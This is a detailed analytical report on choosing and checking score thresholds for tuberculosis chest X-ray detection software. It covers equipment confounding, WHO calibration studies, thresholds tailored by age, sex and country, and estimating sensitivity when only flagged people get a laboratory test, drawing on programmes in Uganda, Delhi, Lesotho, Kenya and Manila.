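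The best-known demonstration is *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs* (2018), by Zech, Badgeley and colleagues. They trained networks on X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, where about a third of the images showed pneumonia, and from the US National Institutes of Health, where about 1% did. A network could identify the source of an image more than 99.9% of the time. Ranking patients by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.86 for pneumonia. A pneumonia network trained on both collections reached 0.93 on new images from the same two places but only 0.82 on images from Indiana. Differences between the patients could explain some of that drop, but testing only on held-back images from the original hospitals would not have revealed it.

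Tuberculosis screening creates the same conditions. In the film study, the portable machine went to events for household contacts and people with HIV, while a truck-mounted machine served mostly older people and people with symptoms. As a result, 5.9% of the people imaged on the portable machine had tuberculosis, compared with 1.3% of those imaged on the truck. A program that used only the identity of the machine would have an AUC of 0.65 on these data. The same calculation for the 12-product study gives 0.65, about the same as two of the products tested there. After that evaluation, the researchers gave the companies the patients' test results to use for training.

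Hospitals produce similar links between the type of X-ray machine and the severity of illness. In *Initial chest radiographs and artificial intelligence (AI) predict clinical outcomes*, a study of Italian COVID-19 patients, staff used portable machines for patients who could not stand. A network trained on such images could learn to associate portable machines with severe illness, and then give healthy villagers higher scores because their X-rays were taken with a portable machine.

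None of this shows that any tuberculosis product has learned to recognise X-ray machines, but the usual check, calculating an AUC for each manufacturer, would not rule it out. *Deep learning improves physician accuracy in the comprehensive detection of abnormalities*, for example, reports AUCs above 0.95 for every machine manufacturer in a test of general chest X-ray software on 20,000 cases. This is good evidence that the software ranks patients well within each make, but one make could still get higher scores than another, because adding the same amount to every score from one make leaves its AUC unchanged.

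### An experiment that would settle it

To measure the effect of equipment properly, researchers would need to X-ray the same people on two machines a few minutes apart, in random order, and run several software products on both images. They should report how many people's scores move above or below each product's threshold when the machine changes, separately for people with and without tuberculosis. Some participants should have both X-rays on the same machine, because a different breath or posture can also change a score. Swapping the detectors between machines would then show whether the detector or another part of the machine is responsible.

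Suppose that, of every 100 people with tuberculosis, the software flags 7 only on the first machine and 2 only on the second, so that sensitivity falls from 90% to 85%. A study that images each patient on both machines would need about 280 people with tuberculosis to have an 80% chance of detecting this fall. Comparing separate groups of patients on each machine would take nearly 1,400 in total.

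The researchers would have to recruit those 280 people by testing sputum, whatever their X-rays showed. If they instead chose people whom the software had flagged on the first machine, some would have scored just above the threshold by luck. Those people would tend to score lower the second time, so the second machine would look worse even if the two machines were identical.

A programme that owns two machines could do part of this without giving anyone a second X-ray, by assigning people to the machines at random. The two groups would then be alike on average, so a difference in flag rates too large to be chance would have to come from the equipment. With 2,000 people on each machine and a flag rate of about 20%, the programme could probably detect a difference of 3.5 percentage points. It would learn much less about missed cases, because at 1% prevalence only about 40 of those 4,000 people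 would have tuberculosis.

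## How is a threshold set for a new site, and how much does tailoring help?

The most reliable way to set a threshold is to X-ray a sample of local people, give them all the reference test, and work out how accurate the software is at each threshold. Where tuberculosis is rare, this takes thousands of people, so many programmes use a cheaper method. Replacing a threshold that is badly wrong for a site can help a programme find many more cases. Adjusting a reasonable threshold for different groups of patients helps much less. In Uganda, setting separate thresholds by age and sex raised sensitivity by about two percentage points.

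### A calibration study, step by step

WHO's *Determining the local calibration of computer-assisted detection (CAD) thresholds and other parameters* is an April 2021 toolkit for programmes that have already decided to use the software and now need a threshold. The main version of its study has five steps.

1. The team decides where and for whom it will use the software, and what it wants to achieve. If a human reader will check the flagged images, the team can aim for high sensitivity and let the reader remove false alarms. If flagged people go straight to the laboratory, saving tests may matter more.
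2. The team enrols everyone aged 15 or over who comes for screening in that setting, one after another, except pregnant women and others who should not have an X-ray.
3. Each person has an X-ray, which the software scores, and gives one or two sputum samples for a laboratory test, preferably Xpert. This includes people who feel well and have a clear X-ray.
4. The team uploads the scores and laboratory results to an online tool, along with the size of the population, the prevalence of tuberculosis and the price of a test. For every threshold, the tool calculates the sensitivity, the specificity, the number of missed cases and the cost.
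5. The team chooses a threshold from the resulting table.

A big-city hospital, a health centre that screens miners and a rural van may each need a separate study.

The tool does not recommend a threshold. The toolkit illustrates the choice with an invented country that wants to screen prisoners, 3% of whom have tuberculosis. The figures fit a prison population of 100,000. At a threshold of 10, the programme would miss 14 cases (about 0.5% of all cases, though the toolkit gives 0.05%) and spend $1.83 million on laboratory tests. But it would test almost 92,000 of the prisoners, so the X-rays would save little. At a threshold of 99, the tests would cost about $63,000, but the programme would miss 93% of cases.

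To choose a threshold between these extremes, the team can apply the cost rule described earlier and keep lowering the threshold until finding one more case would take more tests than that case is worth.

### How many people it takes

Suppose the software's true sensitivity at some threshold is s, and a study includes n people with tuberculosis. In 95% of such studies, the measured sensitivity will fall within 1.96 × √(s(1 − s) / n) of the true value. To keep that margin to 5 percentage points, the study needs

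n = 1.96² × s × (1 − s) / 0.05²

For a sensitivity of 90%, n = 3.84 × 0.9 × 0.1 / 0.0025, or about 138 people with tuberculosis. Nobody knows in advance who they are, so at 1% prevalence the team has to test about 13,800 people to find them.

The table extends this to other prevalences. The times and costs use the toolkit's example figures of ten Xpert tests a day at one site, 20 working days a month and $13 a test.

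| Prevalence | People to test | Months at one site | Cost of tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 27,600 | 138 | $359,000 |
| 1% | 13,800 | 69 | $179,000 |
| 2% | 6,900 | 35 | $90,000 |
| 5% | 2,760 | 14 | $36,000 |
| 10% | 1,380 | 7 | $18,000 |
| 20% | 690 | 3 | $9,000 |

WHO acknowledges that the cost may be prohibitive where prevalence is below 1%. But prevalence is often that low in community screening, where thresholds from clinic studies have failed worst. The Delhi programme described earlier confirmed tuberculosis in about 0.5% of the people it X-rayed.

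Under this formula, a programme that expects 70% sensitivity needs 323 cases, more than twice as many as one that expects 90%, because chance variation is largest when the true figure is near 50%. But at 90% sensitivity, a margin of 5 points means the software could be missing anywhere from 5% to 15% of cases, a threefold range.

### Smaller samples

A team can test fewer people by selecting those with and without tuberculosis separately, often from existing records. Under the toolkit, this case-control study requires only 276 people at 90% sensitivity, 138 with the disease and 138 without. Prevalence doesn't affect the study's size, and the team enters it afterwards to estimate workload and cost.

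The 138 people without tuberculosis are enough only if specificity is also about 90%. If it is 70%, the margin is 1.96 × √(0.7 × 0.3 / 138), or nearly 8 points. A programme that screens 10,000 people at 1% prevalence could then have anywhere from about 2,200 to 3,700 false alarms. Narrowing the margin to 5 points requires 323 people without the disease. A study that tests everyone who comes for screening doesn't have this problem, because it includes thousands of people without tuberculosis.

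A more serious risk is choosing the wrong people for calibration. Records of tuberculosis patients are easiest to find in clinics, but a threshold based on them will probably be too high for a village. WHO says clinic records are unsuitable for calibrating community screening and suggests using national surveys instead. Vanobberghen, Keter and colleagues did this with Lesotho's 2019 survey in *Computer-aided detection thresholds for digital chest radiography interpretation in tuberculosis diagnostic algorithms*. Setting a threshold from a survey is harder, however, when some participants have had no laboratory test.

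According to the Stop TB Partnership's training module, programmes that buy CAD4TB through the Global Drug Facility, a procurement service, can have the supplier, Delft, analyse up to 200 local images for a small calibration, 100 from people with tuberculosis and 100 "normal". With 100 cases, the margin of error around a sensitivity of 90% is about 6 percentage points either way, which is good for so little work. But if "normal" means a clear X-ray rather than a negative laboratory test, the sample leaves out people who have old scars but not tuberculosis, and the specificity will look too high. Delft offers the service only once, so a programme that starts screening a different population needs another method.

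### Four strategies, and what programmes do

The same module describes four ways to set a threshold.

| Strategy | How it works | Local data needed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set and forget | Keep a threshold from the supplier, a publication or an earlier project | None | Assumes that the new population resembles the old one |
| Reactive adjustment | Move the threshold in small steps when something looks wrong, such as a low share of positive tests | Scores and laboratory results from routine work | Has no statistical method behind it |
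| Iterative calibration | Set a target, such as the share of people sent for testing, and adjust after each round of data until the programme reaches it | The same, ideally with results for people below the threshold too | Takes statistical skill, and can't measure sensitivity directly if only flagged people have a test |
| Full calibration study | Follow the WHO toolkit | Laboratory results for everyone in the sample | Takes a large sample when prevalence is low |

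The Stop TB Partnership and Google proposed iterative calibration. The Partnership accepts that "set and forget" may be a practical compromise for a programme without the resources for anything else. According to the module, only the manufacturer can change the threshold inside the software, so a programme has to contact the supplier for even a small adjustment.

*Early user perspectives on using computer-aided detection software* (Creswell, Vo and colleagues, 2023) reports the experience of people who had used or supported the software in Bangladesh, Nigeria, Peru, Vietnam and several other countries. It describes the early ways of choosing thresholds as "diverse and unstructured", and argues that full calibration studies tend to be impractical because they cost too much, delay the software's use and need repeating whenever the population, product or version changes.

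The last objection is only partly right. The toolkit's model consent form covers the use of participants' anonymised X-rays in later calibration studies. A programme that keeps those X-rays and the laboratory results can run a new version of the software on the images and choose a new threshold without recruiting anyone. It needs new participants only when the people being screened or the X-ray equipment change.

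Experienced users often compared the software with a human reader instead. For a short period both read every image, and anyone whose image either flagged as abnormal gave sputum for testing. If none of the people flagged only by the human reader had tuberculosis, the users concluded that the software was at least as sensitive as the reader. This is much cheaper than testing everyone, but it can't reveal cases that both missed. It also takes a fair number of disagreements to be convincing, because even if 100 people flagged only by the reader all test negative, up to 3% of such people could still have tuberculosis that the test would detect.

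*Computer-aided interpretation of chest radiography reveals the spectrum of tuberculosis* describes using a radiologist's readings to lower the threshold in KwaZulu-Natal, but recommends testing the sputum of everyone in a pilot instead. The Tondo project also used its radiologists, setting its first threshold to match the share of people they referred. Carnimeo, Min and colleagues, who describe the project, write that WHO's toolkit may be impractical for some programmes and that the Stop TB Partnership's guide lacks step-by-step instructions.

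Users also told Creswell and colleagues that they valued being able to raise the threshold where laboratories were busy and lower it where they had spare capacity, even within one screening campaign. This is sensible under the cost rule described earlier, because a test is worth more when tests are scarce. But it also makes a person's chance of getting a test depend partly on how busy the local laboratory is.

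### Separate thresholds by age and sex in Uganda

Even a programme with a reasonable overall threshold might do better by setting different thresholds for different people. Sung and colleagues tested this in the Ugandan study described earlier. Their teams set up tents near health centres and in busy places such as markets and transport hubs, and invited anyone aged 15 or over, with or without symptoms. They used portable X-ray machines and qXR version 3.2.

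The threshold for a sputum test started at 0.5, the manufacturer's recommendation. Over the first five months the researchers lowered it to 0.1, partly to learn more about people with lower scores. The main comparison uses the 45,758 people screened after that, out of 52,835 in total. Nobody who scored below 0.1 had a sputum test, so the sensitivities depend on an assumption about how many of those people had tuberculosis. The gap between the two approaches barely depends on that assumption.

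Each of the four thresholds given earlier is the score at which the chance of a positive Xpert result reaches about 2%, or one case for every 50 tests. Men and women have separate thresholds, both under 40 and at 40 or over.

Equalising the chance of a positive result at the threshold across groups finds the most cases for a given number of tests. Suppose the lowest-scoring young man who gets a test has a 4% chance of a positive result, and the lowest-scoring older woman who gets one has a 1% chance. Giving her test to a young man who scored just below him would be more likely to find a case. Such swaps stop helping once the chance at the threshold is the same in every group.

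To measure the gain from using four thresholds, the researchers compared them with a single threshold that had the same overall specificity. They repeated the analysis with thresholds set at a 1% chance, and with thresholds that differed only by sex or only by age.

| Thresholds vary by | Chance of a positive test at the threshold | Sensitivity with separate thresholds | Sensitivity with one threshold | p-value |
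|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age and sex | 2% | 76.9% | 75.0% | 0.046 |
| Age and sex | 1% | 85.1% | 83.5% | 0.18 |
| Sex | 2% | 75.9% | 75.0% | 0.55 |
| Sex | 1% | 87.0% | 87.0% | 1.00 |
| Age | 2% | 76.6% | 77.2% | 0.48 |
| Age | 1% | 82.9% | 82.3% | 0.68 |

(For age and sex together, specificity was 96.1% in the first row and 91.0% in the second.)

The confidence intervals imply that the comparison included about 320 people with tuberculosis, so the gain of 1.9 points amounts to about six people. One p-value just under 0.05 among six comparisons is weak evidence. The gain was 1.5 points when the researchers counted the faintest positive results on Xpert Ultra as negative, and 1.0 point when they included people screened in the first five months. Neither of these smaller gains was statistically significant.

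Setting separate thresholds by age and sex probably still helps a little. It performed better in every version of the analysis, and information about who is at higher risk should be useful. But the researchers chose the four thresholds and measured accuracy on the same people, which favours the more complicated method. They call for validation in other populations and with other products.

There was little room for a larger gain. About 71% of the people who tested positive scored 0.9 or more, so any of these schemes would have flagged them. Only 14% scored between 0.5 and 0.89, the range where the groups' thresholds mostly differ. A product that spreads its scores more evenly, as CAD4TB does, might benefit more from tailoring.

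The overall level of the threshold mattered far more. Lowering it from 0.5 to 0.1 for everyone raised estimated sensitivity from 79.1% to 89.9% but reduced specificity from 94.8% to 83.6%. Of the 4,587 people with scores from 0.1 to 0.49 and a valid Xpert result, 55 tested positive, an average of about 83 tests per case. It took about 46 tests to find a case among people who scored between 0.3 and 0.49, and about 127 among those who scored between 0.1 and 0.19. A programme willing to use 100 tests to find a case would therefore set its threshold somewhere between 0.2 and 0.3, and only one willing to use about 130 would lower it to 0.1.

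### Separate thresholds for seven countries

Worodria and colleagues looked at thresholds for whole countries as well as for groups of patients. They compared seven products in outpatients with a cough from seven countries. When each product had a single threshold that caught 90% of cases across all the countries, specificity ranged from 30.9% to 73.5%. CAD4TB had the highest specificity, and qXR and Lunit's product also reached the 70% that WHO's older target required.

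In an earlier analysis of the same cohort, which covered five of the products, a single CAD4TB threshold of about 36 caught 80% of people with tuberculosis in Tanzania and more than 90% in Vietnam, South Africa and Madagascar. The researchers then set each country's threshold to catch 90% of its own cases.

| Country | Change needed to reach 90% sensitivity | Specificity with the country's own threshold |
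|---|---|---|
| Vietnam, South Africa, Madagascar | Raise the threshold | 77–81% |
| India, Philippines, Uganda | Lower the threshold | 64–68% |
| Tanzania | Lower the threshold | 48% |

With a single threshold for all countries, specificity ranged from 67% to 84%. Separate thresholds made sensitivity equal across countries, but specificity then varied more, from 48% to 81%. In most countries, the separate threshold raised either sensitivity or specificity and lowered the other, with little overall gain in accuracy.

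Raising sensitivity from 80% to 90% could still be worthwhile in Tanzania. If 20% of the patients who come with a cough have tuberculosis, the change would find 20 more cases among 1,000 of them. Specificity falls by at least 19 points, so at least 155 more people without tuberculosis would be tested. If the fall is close to that minimum, finding each extra case would take about nine more tests, far fewer than the 83 in Uganda.

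Switching products helped more than changing the threshold. At 90% sensitivity in Tanzania, qXR had a specificity of 64%, compared with CAD4TB's 48%, and the confidence intervals don't overlap. This probably overstates qXR's advantage a little, because the best result among five products in a small national sample is partly due to luck.

Separate thresholds for groups of patients had similar effects. CAD4TB needed a lower threshold to catch 90% of women with tuberculosis, and at that threshold its specificity among women was 64%. Tailored thresholds did not improve results for people with HIV, those aged 50 or over, or those who had already had tuberculosis, probably because the scores of people with and without tuberculosis overlap more in these groups.

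### Putting patient details into a model

Instead of setting a threshold for each group, researchers can combine the score with other facts about the person. Geric, Tavaziva and colleagues (2024), in *Breaking the threshold*, did this with records from four studies of people tested for tuberculosis. They used 4,733 patients with complete data, 805 of whom had the disease. Their method was logistic regression, which in its simplest form adds up a weight for each characteristic:

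log-odds of tuberculosis = a + b × score + c × age + (weights for sex, HIV, earlier tuberculosis and study site)

The programme then tests everyone whose log-odds exceed a chosen level. This in effect gives each combination of characteristics its own score threshold, which is lower for people whose characteristics make tuberculosis more likely. The model estimates each weight from all the patients, so it doesn't need a large sample of, say, older women with HIV, as setting a separate threshold for them would.

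At 90% sensitivity, the model raised specificity from 71% to 75% for one product and from 69% to 75% for the other. Among 1,000 patients like these, that would avoid about 33 tests (roughly 8%) with the first product and about 50 (roughly 12%) with the second.

These gains include the effect of knowing which study a patient came from. If tuberculosis was more common in some of the studies, the site weight would work much like a separate threshold for each place, and age, HIV and medical history would account for only part of the gains. A new clinic has no site weight and would have to estimate one from local data, which brings back part of the calibration problem. The fairest test would be to fit the model on three of the studies and measure its accuracy on the fourth.

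### Two gains that are easy to confuse

Claims that tailoring makes the software much more accurate often combine two effects. Replacing a wrong threshold moves a programme to a different point on the same ROC curve. This can change sensitivity enormously, but higher sensitivity comes with lower specificity. Using extra information about patients can raise the curve, so that the programme finds more cases with the same number of false alarms.

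| Change | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| CAD4TB in South Africa, threshold lowered from 50 to 3 | 64% to over 90% | about 90% to 56% |
| qXR in Uganda, threshold lowered from 0.5 to 0.1 | 79% to 90% | 95% to 84% |
| qXR in Uganda, one threshold replaced by four | 75.0% to 76.9% | 96.1%, unchanged |
| Score replaced by a model, four pooled studies | 90%, unchanged | 71% to 75%, and 69% to 75% |

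The first two changes are much larger, but whether they are improvements depends on how the programme weighs a missed case against a wasted test. The last two are improvements however it weighs them, provided they hold up in new patients. A programme with limited time should therefore check its overall threshold first. Age and sex thresholds can't make up for an overall threshold that misses a third of cases, and they are easy to add later because staff already record both.

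### Thresholds fitted to too few people

Any threshold chosen from data partly reflects chance, especially when there are few cases. With 138 cases, a team might choose the highest threshold that still detects 125 of them, or just over 90%. The true sensitivity of that threshold in new patients from the same population would probably be between 84% and 94%.

Suppose a subgroup has only 20 cases, and the team chooses the highest threshold that catches 18 of them. The true sensitivity could be anywhere from 68% to 97%. On average it would be about 86%, lower than the 90% seen in the sample, because the team chose the highest threshold that worked for those 20 people.

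Four groups with the toolkit's 138 cases each would require 552 cases. At 1% prevalence, finding that many would mean testing at least 55,200 people, and more if the groups differ in size or prevalence. Even the Ugandan study had only about 320 cases across its four groups.

Equalising the chance of a positive test, as Sung and colleagues did, depends instead on having enough people who score close to the threshold. To tell a 2% chance from 1% or 3%, a programme needs about 750 test results from people in a narrow band of scores. In the Ugandan data, 178 women of all ages had scores between 0.8 and 0.89, and seven tested positive. The true chance for such women could be anywhere from under 2% to about 8%.

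The men's threshold looks unstable too. Using only people screened after the first five months, the researchers estimated that men had a 2% chance of testing positive at a score of 0.52. But in the full data, 2.5% of men who scored between 0.3 and 0.39 tested positive, which suggests a threshold closer to 0.3. The full data added only the people screened in the first five months, who made up 13% of the total.

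A misplaced threshold does less harm where the chance of disease rises slowly with the score. For women aged 40 or over, the chance was 1% at a score of 0.44 and 2% at 0.89. Moving their threshold within that range changes who gets a test, but the people affected all have a similar chance of disease. A cautious programme could start with its overall threshold, change it for a group only when the evidence is strong, and check the result on the next few thousand people before relying on it.

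### Is it fair to give people different thresholds?

If Uganda used separate thresholds of about 0.52 for men and 0.81 for women, a man who scored 0.7 would have a sputum test and a woman with the same score would not. The argument for this is that she is less likely to have tuberculosis. Finding each case took 71 tests among women who scored between 0.5 and 0.79, compared with 36 among men who scored between 0.3 and 0.49. Moving tests from those women to those men would find about twice as many cases per test.

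But the women who do have tuberculosis would bear the cost. Of the people who tested positive in Uganda, a shared threshold of 0.5 would have flagged 87% of the men and 83% of the women. Raising the women's threshold to 0.8 would have cut their figure to 75%, widening the gap from 4 points to 11. (These shares leave out anyone who scored below 0.1.)

When prevalence and scores differ between groups, a programme generally can't give every group the same threshold, the same chance of disease at the threshold and the same sensitivity all at once. If a missed case does equal harm to a man and a woman, an equal chance of disease is the easiest to defend, because it applies one standard of risk to everyone and finds the most cases for a given number of tests. A programme can still choose to detect tuberculosis as reliably in women as in men, but this takes roughly 71 tests for each additional woman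 found to have the disease.

A missed case does more harm in people with HIV because they are more likely to die of tuberculosis. The same cost rule therefore justifies testing them at a lower chance of disease, even though many more of them would have needless tests. But staff can only apply a lower threshold to people whose HIV status they know. In Uganda, 45% of the people screened had an unknown status, and those with undiagnosed HIV, who are not on treatment, would have had the ordinary threshold.

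## How can a programme tell what the software misses and whether it still works?

A programme soon notices when its software raises too many false alarms, because the laboratory tests the people it flags. But a person with tuberculosis who scores below the threshold goes home without a test, and their record looks the same as a healthy person's. The only direct way to count these missed cases is to test some of the people the software did not flag. Cheaper methods depend on assumptions about people nobody tested, and changing the assumption can move the estimated sensitivity by ten percentage points or more.

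### What Delhi's results leave out

Statisticians call it partial verification when only some people, usually those flagged, have the reference test. The Delhi slum programme is a clear example. Its team published the results in the Indian Journal of Tuberculosis in August 2026, and The Pioneer reported the counts from 3,566 screening camps in 349 slum areas.

| | Test positive | Test negative | No test |
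|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged (18,377 people) | 877 | 15,989 | 1,511 |
| Not flagged (150,191 people) | – | – | 150,191 |

If the 1,511 flagged people who skipped the test had tuberculosis as often as those who took it, the software flagged about 956 people with the disease. Its sensitivity would be 100% and its specificity 89.6% if it missed nobody, or 49% and 89.5% if it missed 1,000 people with the disease. Routine data therefore give a good estimate of specificity when the disease is rare, but almost no information about sensitivity.

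A programme can get a rough idea of how many cases it misses by comparing the number it confirms with an outside estimate of prevalence. The Union, a lung-health organisation that helped run the programme, gives a prevalence of 747 per 100,000 for Delhi in *Accelerating an end to TB in urban India*. At that rate, 1,259 of the people screened would have had tuberculosis, and the programme confirmed 70% of that number. The other 30% would include people the software missed, people who skipped the test and people whose sputum test was wrongly negative.

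But the figure of 747 is for the whole of Delhi, and the programme screened only about one in eleven residents of these slums. If 1% of those who came had tuberculosis, which is plausible in a crowded slum, the programme found 52% of them. If the camps attracted healthier people than average, it may have found nearly everyone who had the disease. This kind of comparison is therefore too rough to measure sensitivity, though it can show that a programme is failing badly.

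### One assumption, two very different results in Uganda

In the Ugandan study of age and sex thresholds, 43,886 of the 52,835 people screened scored below 0.1 and were never asked for sputum. To calculate sensitivity, Sung and colleagues had to assume what share of them had tuberculosis. They mainly assumed 0.1%, based on another Ugandan study that had tested everyone. They also tried 0.3%, the estimated national prevalence of tuberculosis that Xpert can detect.

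| Assumed share with tuberculosis below 0.1 | AUC | Sensitivity at 0.5 | Sensitivity at 0.1 | Specificity at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.92 | 79.1% | 89.9% | 94.8% |
| 0.3% | 0.83 | 65.6% | 74.5% | 94.8% |

These sensitivities imply that the main analysis included roughly 290 confirmed cases. An assumed rate of 0.1% adds about 32 unseen cases, and 0.3% adds nearly 100. These small percentages add so many cases because they apply to five-sixths of everyone screened.

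The AUC falls because the researchers placed the unseen cases at random among the people scoring below 0.1, where each case outranks only about 42% of healthy people on average. Without unseen cases, the AUC would be about 0.98. Sung and colleagues describe the AUC as reasonably robust to the assumption, which seems generous given that it ranges from 0.83 to 0.92.

It is hard to say which assumption is closer to the truth. Among people who scored between 0.1 and 0.19, 0.8% of those tested were positive, so the 0.1% assumption requires a steep drop just below the cut-off. That could easily happen if most of the untested people scored close to zero. But the team deliberately worked in places where it expected a lot of tuberculosis, so the national average isn't unreasonably high for people with near-normal X-rays. A programme using a threshold of 0.1 would almost reach WHO's 90% target under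 the 0.1% assumption, but would miss a quarter of cases under the national-average assumption.

Comparisons between two thresholds are much more reliable. Raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.5 loses 12% of the cases found at 0.1, whichever assumption is right, because people who score below 0.1 are missed at both thresholds.

The same reasoning lets researchers compare two screening methods without testing everyone. Reither, Vanobberghen and colleagues (2026), in *Community-based tuberculosis screening with computer-aided detection technology*, screened 20,023 people in Lesotho and South Africa. They compared CAD4TB alone with a method that added a blood test for inflammation when the score was in a middle range. Together the two methods found 73 cases. CAD4TB alone found 69 of them, and the method with the blood test found 60. Adding the blood test led to 13% fewer cases being found and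 raised the cost per case from $5,454 to $7,486. The software's 69 out of 73, or 94.5%, is not its sensitivity, because the 73 leave out everyone with tuberculosis who scored too low for a laboratory test under either method.

### Six ways to fill in the missing results

Vanobberghen and colleagues tested how much such assumptions matter, using version 7 of CAD4TB on X-rays of 17,070 people from Lesotho's 2019 national survey. Survey staff asked for sputum only from people with symptoms or an X-ray suggestive of tuberculosis, which left out 11,177 people. Another 679 should have had a result but didn't, for reasons such as a contaminated culture. Of the 5,214 people with a result, 142 had tuberculosis.

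The simplest options are to drop the people without a result or to count them as healthy. Multiple imputation is more elaborate. It uses a statistical model, fitted to data from the people who were tested, to estimate how the chance of tuberculosis depends on age, sex, symptoms, X-ray reading and CAD score. It then fills in each missing result at random according to that chance. The researchers repeated this 80 times and combined the answers.

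Imputation assumes that data are "missing at random", which here means that a tested and an untested person with the same recorded characteristics are equally likely to have tuberculosis. That is reasonable for someone whose culture was contaminated, but much less so for people with no symptoms and a normal X-ray, because the model had no results from anyone like them and had to extrapolate.

The table shows the results at a threshold of 13. "Not asked" refers to the 11,177 people with no symptoms and a normal X-ray.

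| Treatment of people without a result | Estimated prevalence | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop all of them | 2.7% | 90.1% | 55.4% |
| Count all of them as healthy | 0.83% | 90.1% | 74.2% |
| Count those not asked as healthy, drop the others | 0.87% | 90.1% | 74.9% |
| Count those not asked as healthy, impute the others | 0.89% | 89.7% | 74.2% |
| Impute all of them | 1.1% | 79.2% | 74.3% |
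| Latent class model | 1.2% | 83.2% | 74.9% |

(A latent class model treats the laboratory result as fallible too, and the Kenyan analysis below shows how it works.)

Dropping the untested people gives far too low a specificity, as in the South African survey. The other five methods give similar specificities, but their sensitivities differ by 11 points, so they lead to different thresholds. Counting untested people as healthy puts the threshold for 90% sensitivity at 13. Imputing a result for every untested person, or using the latent class model, puts it at about 3, which lowers specificity to 38%. At the lower threshold, a programme would need more than 6,000 laboratory tests for every 10,000 people screened, instead of about 2,600.

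Vanobberghen and colleagues prefer to count untested people as healthy. They have some reason to distrust full imputation, which added anywhere from 15 to 222 cases across its 80 repetitions. They estimate that only about five of the people not asked for sputum had tuberculosis. But this assumes that X-ray readers find 94.7% of tuberculosis in people without symptoms, the same share as in people with symptoms.

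### What appears when everyone gives sputum

Studies that test everyone cast doubt on that assumption. *Screening for asymptomatic tuberculosis among adults with household exposure to pulmonary tuberculosis* (Mendelsohn, Mulenga and colleagues, 2025) describes a study of 979 South African adults who had recently shared a home with a tuberculosis patient. All were asked for sputum, whatever their symptoms or X-ray results. The study found tuberculosis in 51, of whom 42 had no symptoms. Among those with tuberculosis, a human reader considered the X-ray abnormal in eight of the nine with symptoms, but in only 23 (56%) of the 41 without symptoms who had an X-ray.

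The difference also appears across studies. WHO's figure of 94% for the sensitivity of X-ray screening comes mainly from surveys that tested only people with symptoms or abnormal X-rays. Mendelsohn and colleagues pooled ten studies that tested everyone and got 62%. The individual results ranged from 25% to 97%, so the average isn't much use for any particular place, but 94% seems unlikely to be typical. These studies used human readers. Software may notice some signs that they overlook, but it can't detect disease that leaves no mark on the image.

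In Lesotho, 78 of the 142 confirmed cases had no symptoms, and field readers had judged all 78 X-rays suggestive of tuberculosis. If the readers had caught only 56% of cases without symptoms, they would have missed about 61 more, instead of five. If all 61 also scored below 13, the software's sensitivity would be 63%.

That is probably too pessimistic. The survey's field readers were told to mark anything doubtful, and they marked 28% of all X-rays, so they probably missed fewer cases than the South African readers. Household contacts may also have earlier disease than people in a general survey.

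For unknown reasons, 128 people in the survey with no symptoms and a normal X-ray had a laboratory test anyway, and none had tuberculosis. That is far too few people to check reliably for missed cases. If 61 of the 11,177 people had the disease, a random group of 128 would still contain no cases about half the time.

### A model in which nobody's true status is known

Mungai, Ong‘angò and colleagues used version 6 of CAD4TB to analyse 61,848 X-rays from Kenya's 2016 survey (*Accuracy of computer-aided chest X-ray in community-based tuberculosis screening*). Only 8,996 of the people X-rayed had given sputum, and 298 had confirmed tuberculosis.

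They used a latent class model, which treats each person's true disease status as hidden. A long cough, the clinical officers' reading of the X-ray, the software's score and the laboratory result are all imperfect signs of it. They fitted the model by finding the prevalence and error rates that best explain the combinations of signs in the data. If people with high scores and abnormal readings usually test positive, for example, that pattern helps to estimate the error rates of all three signs. The model can then estimate the chance of disease in people who had no laboratory test.

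Such a model needs some values supplied in advance, because many combinations of prevalence and error rates can fit the same data. Mungai and colleagues used the survey's prevalence estimate, 558 per 100,000, as a starting point and fixed the specificity of the laboratory tests at 99%. The model estimated prevalence at 568 per 100,000. This is weak confirmation, because the survey's figure went into the model and the survey had not tested people without a long cough or a suspicious X-ray.

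In the model, the software had an AUC of 0.97, with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity at a threshold of 61. Yet a quarter of the 298 people with laboratory-confirmed tuberculosis scored below 58. A threshold of 61 would therefore have missed more than a quarter of them, compared with the 10% implied by the model's sensitivity estimate.

The assumed laboratory error rate probably explains much of this. If 1% of healthy people test positive by mistake, about 87 of the 298 confirmed cases were errors, and a model would tend to classify those with low scores and clear X-rays as the errors. But 1% seems too high. In Uganda, only three of 1,124 women who scored between 0.1 and 0.19 tested positive, even counting the faintest results, and some of the three may really have been ill. The laboratories and tests differed, so Uganda's error rate may not apply exactly in Kenya, but the Kenyan sensitivity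 estimate is probably too high.

Latent class models are still useful because they account for errors in laboratory tests, which the simpler methods do not. A programme that relies on one should rerun it with other values for the fixed quantities, in this case perhaps a laboratory specificity of 99.9%, and check whether the threshold changes.

### Steering by the flag rate in Manila

The Tondo project in Manila had no survey to draw on and used figures it could collect daily. Carnimeo, Min and colleagues describe how Médecins Sans Frontières set and adjusted the threshold there between October 2022 and October 2023.

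Before the project used the software, its radiologists read 641 X-rays and sent 224 people (35%) for a laboratory test. Staff ran the same images through CAD4TB version 7 and ranked the scores. The 224th highest was 27.03, so a threshold of 27 would have flagged the same number of people. They set it slightly lower, at 25, to be safe. This method matches the number of referrals, but the software may flag different people, so its sensitivity could be higher or lower than the radiologists'.

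The laboratory could take about 30 samples a day from people flagged by the software, and the team screened up to 87 people a day, so the software could flag no more than about 35% of them. After two weeks at a threshold of 25, the software was flagging 37.5%, and staff raised the threshold to 28. They raised it again, to 32, in July 2023.

| Threshold | Screened | Flagged | Tested | Confirmed | Share of tests positive | Yield |
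|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 88 | 33 (37.5%) | 32 | 2 | 6.2% | 2.3% |
| 28 | 7,994 | 2,608 (32.6%) | 2,585 | 392 | 15.2% | 4.9% |
| 32 | 5,658 | 1,396 (24.7%) | 1,377 | 239 | 17.4% | 4.2% |

The project reports screening 14,739 people and finding 633 cases. The case counts for the three periods add up to 633, but the numbers screened add up to only 13,740, so the overall yield was either 4.3% or 4.6%.

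Staff had good evidence for raising the threshold to 32, because they had been testing people who scored from 28 to 31. Of those people, 1.5% tested positive, compared with 3.5% of people who scored from 32 to 35. By the project's count, a threshold of 32 would have avoided 402 tests and missed seven of 340 cases, or 2%. That is 57 tests avoided for each missed case, so a programme that considers a missed case as bad as 49 wasted tests would accept the change.

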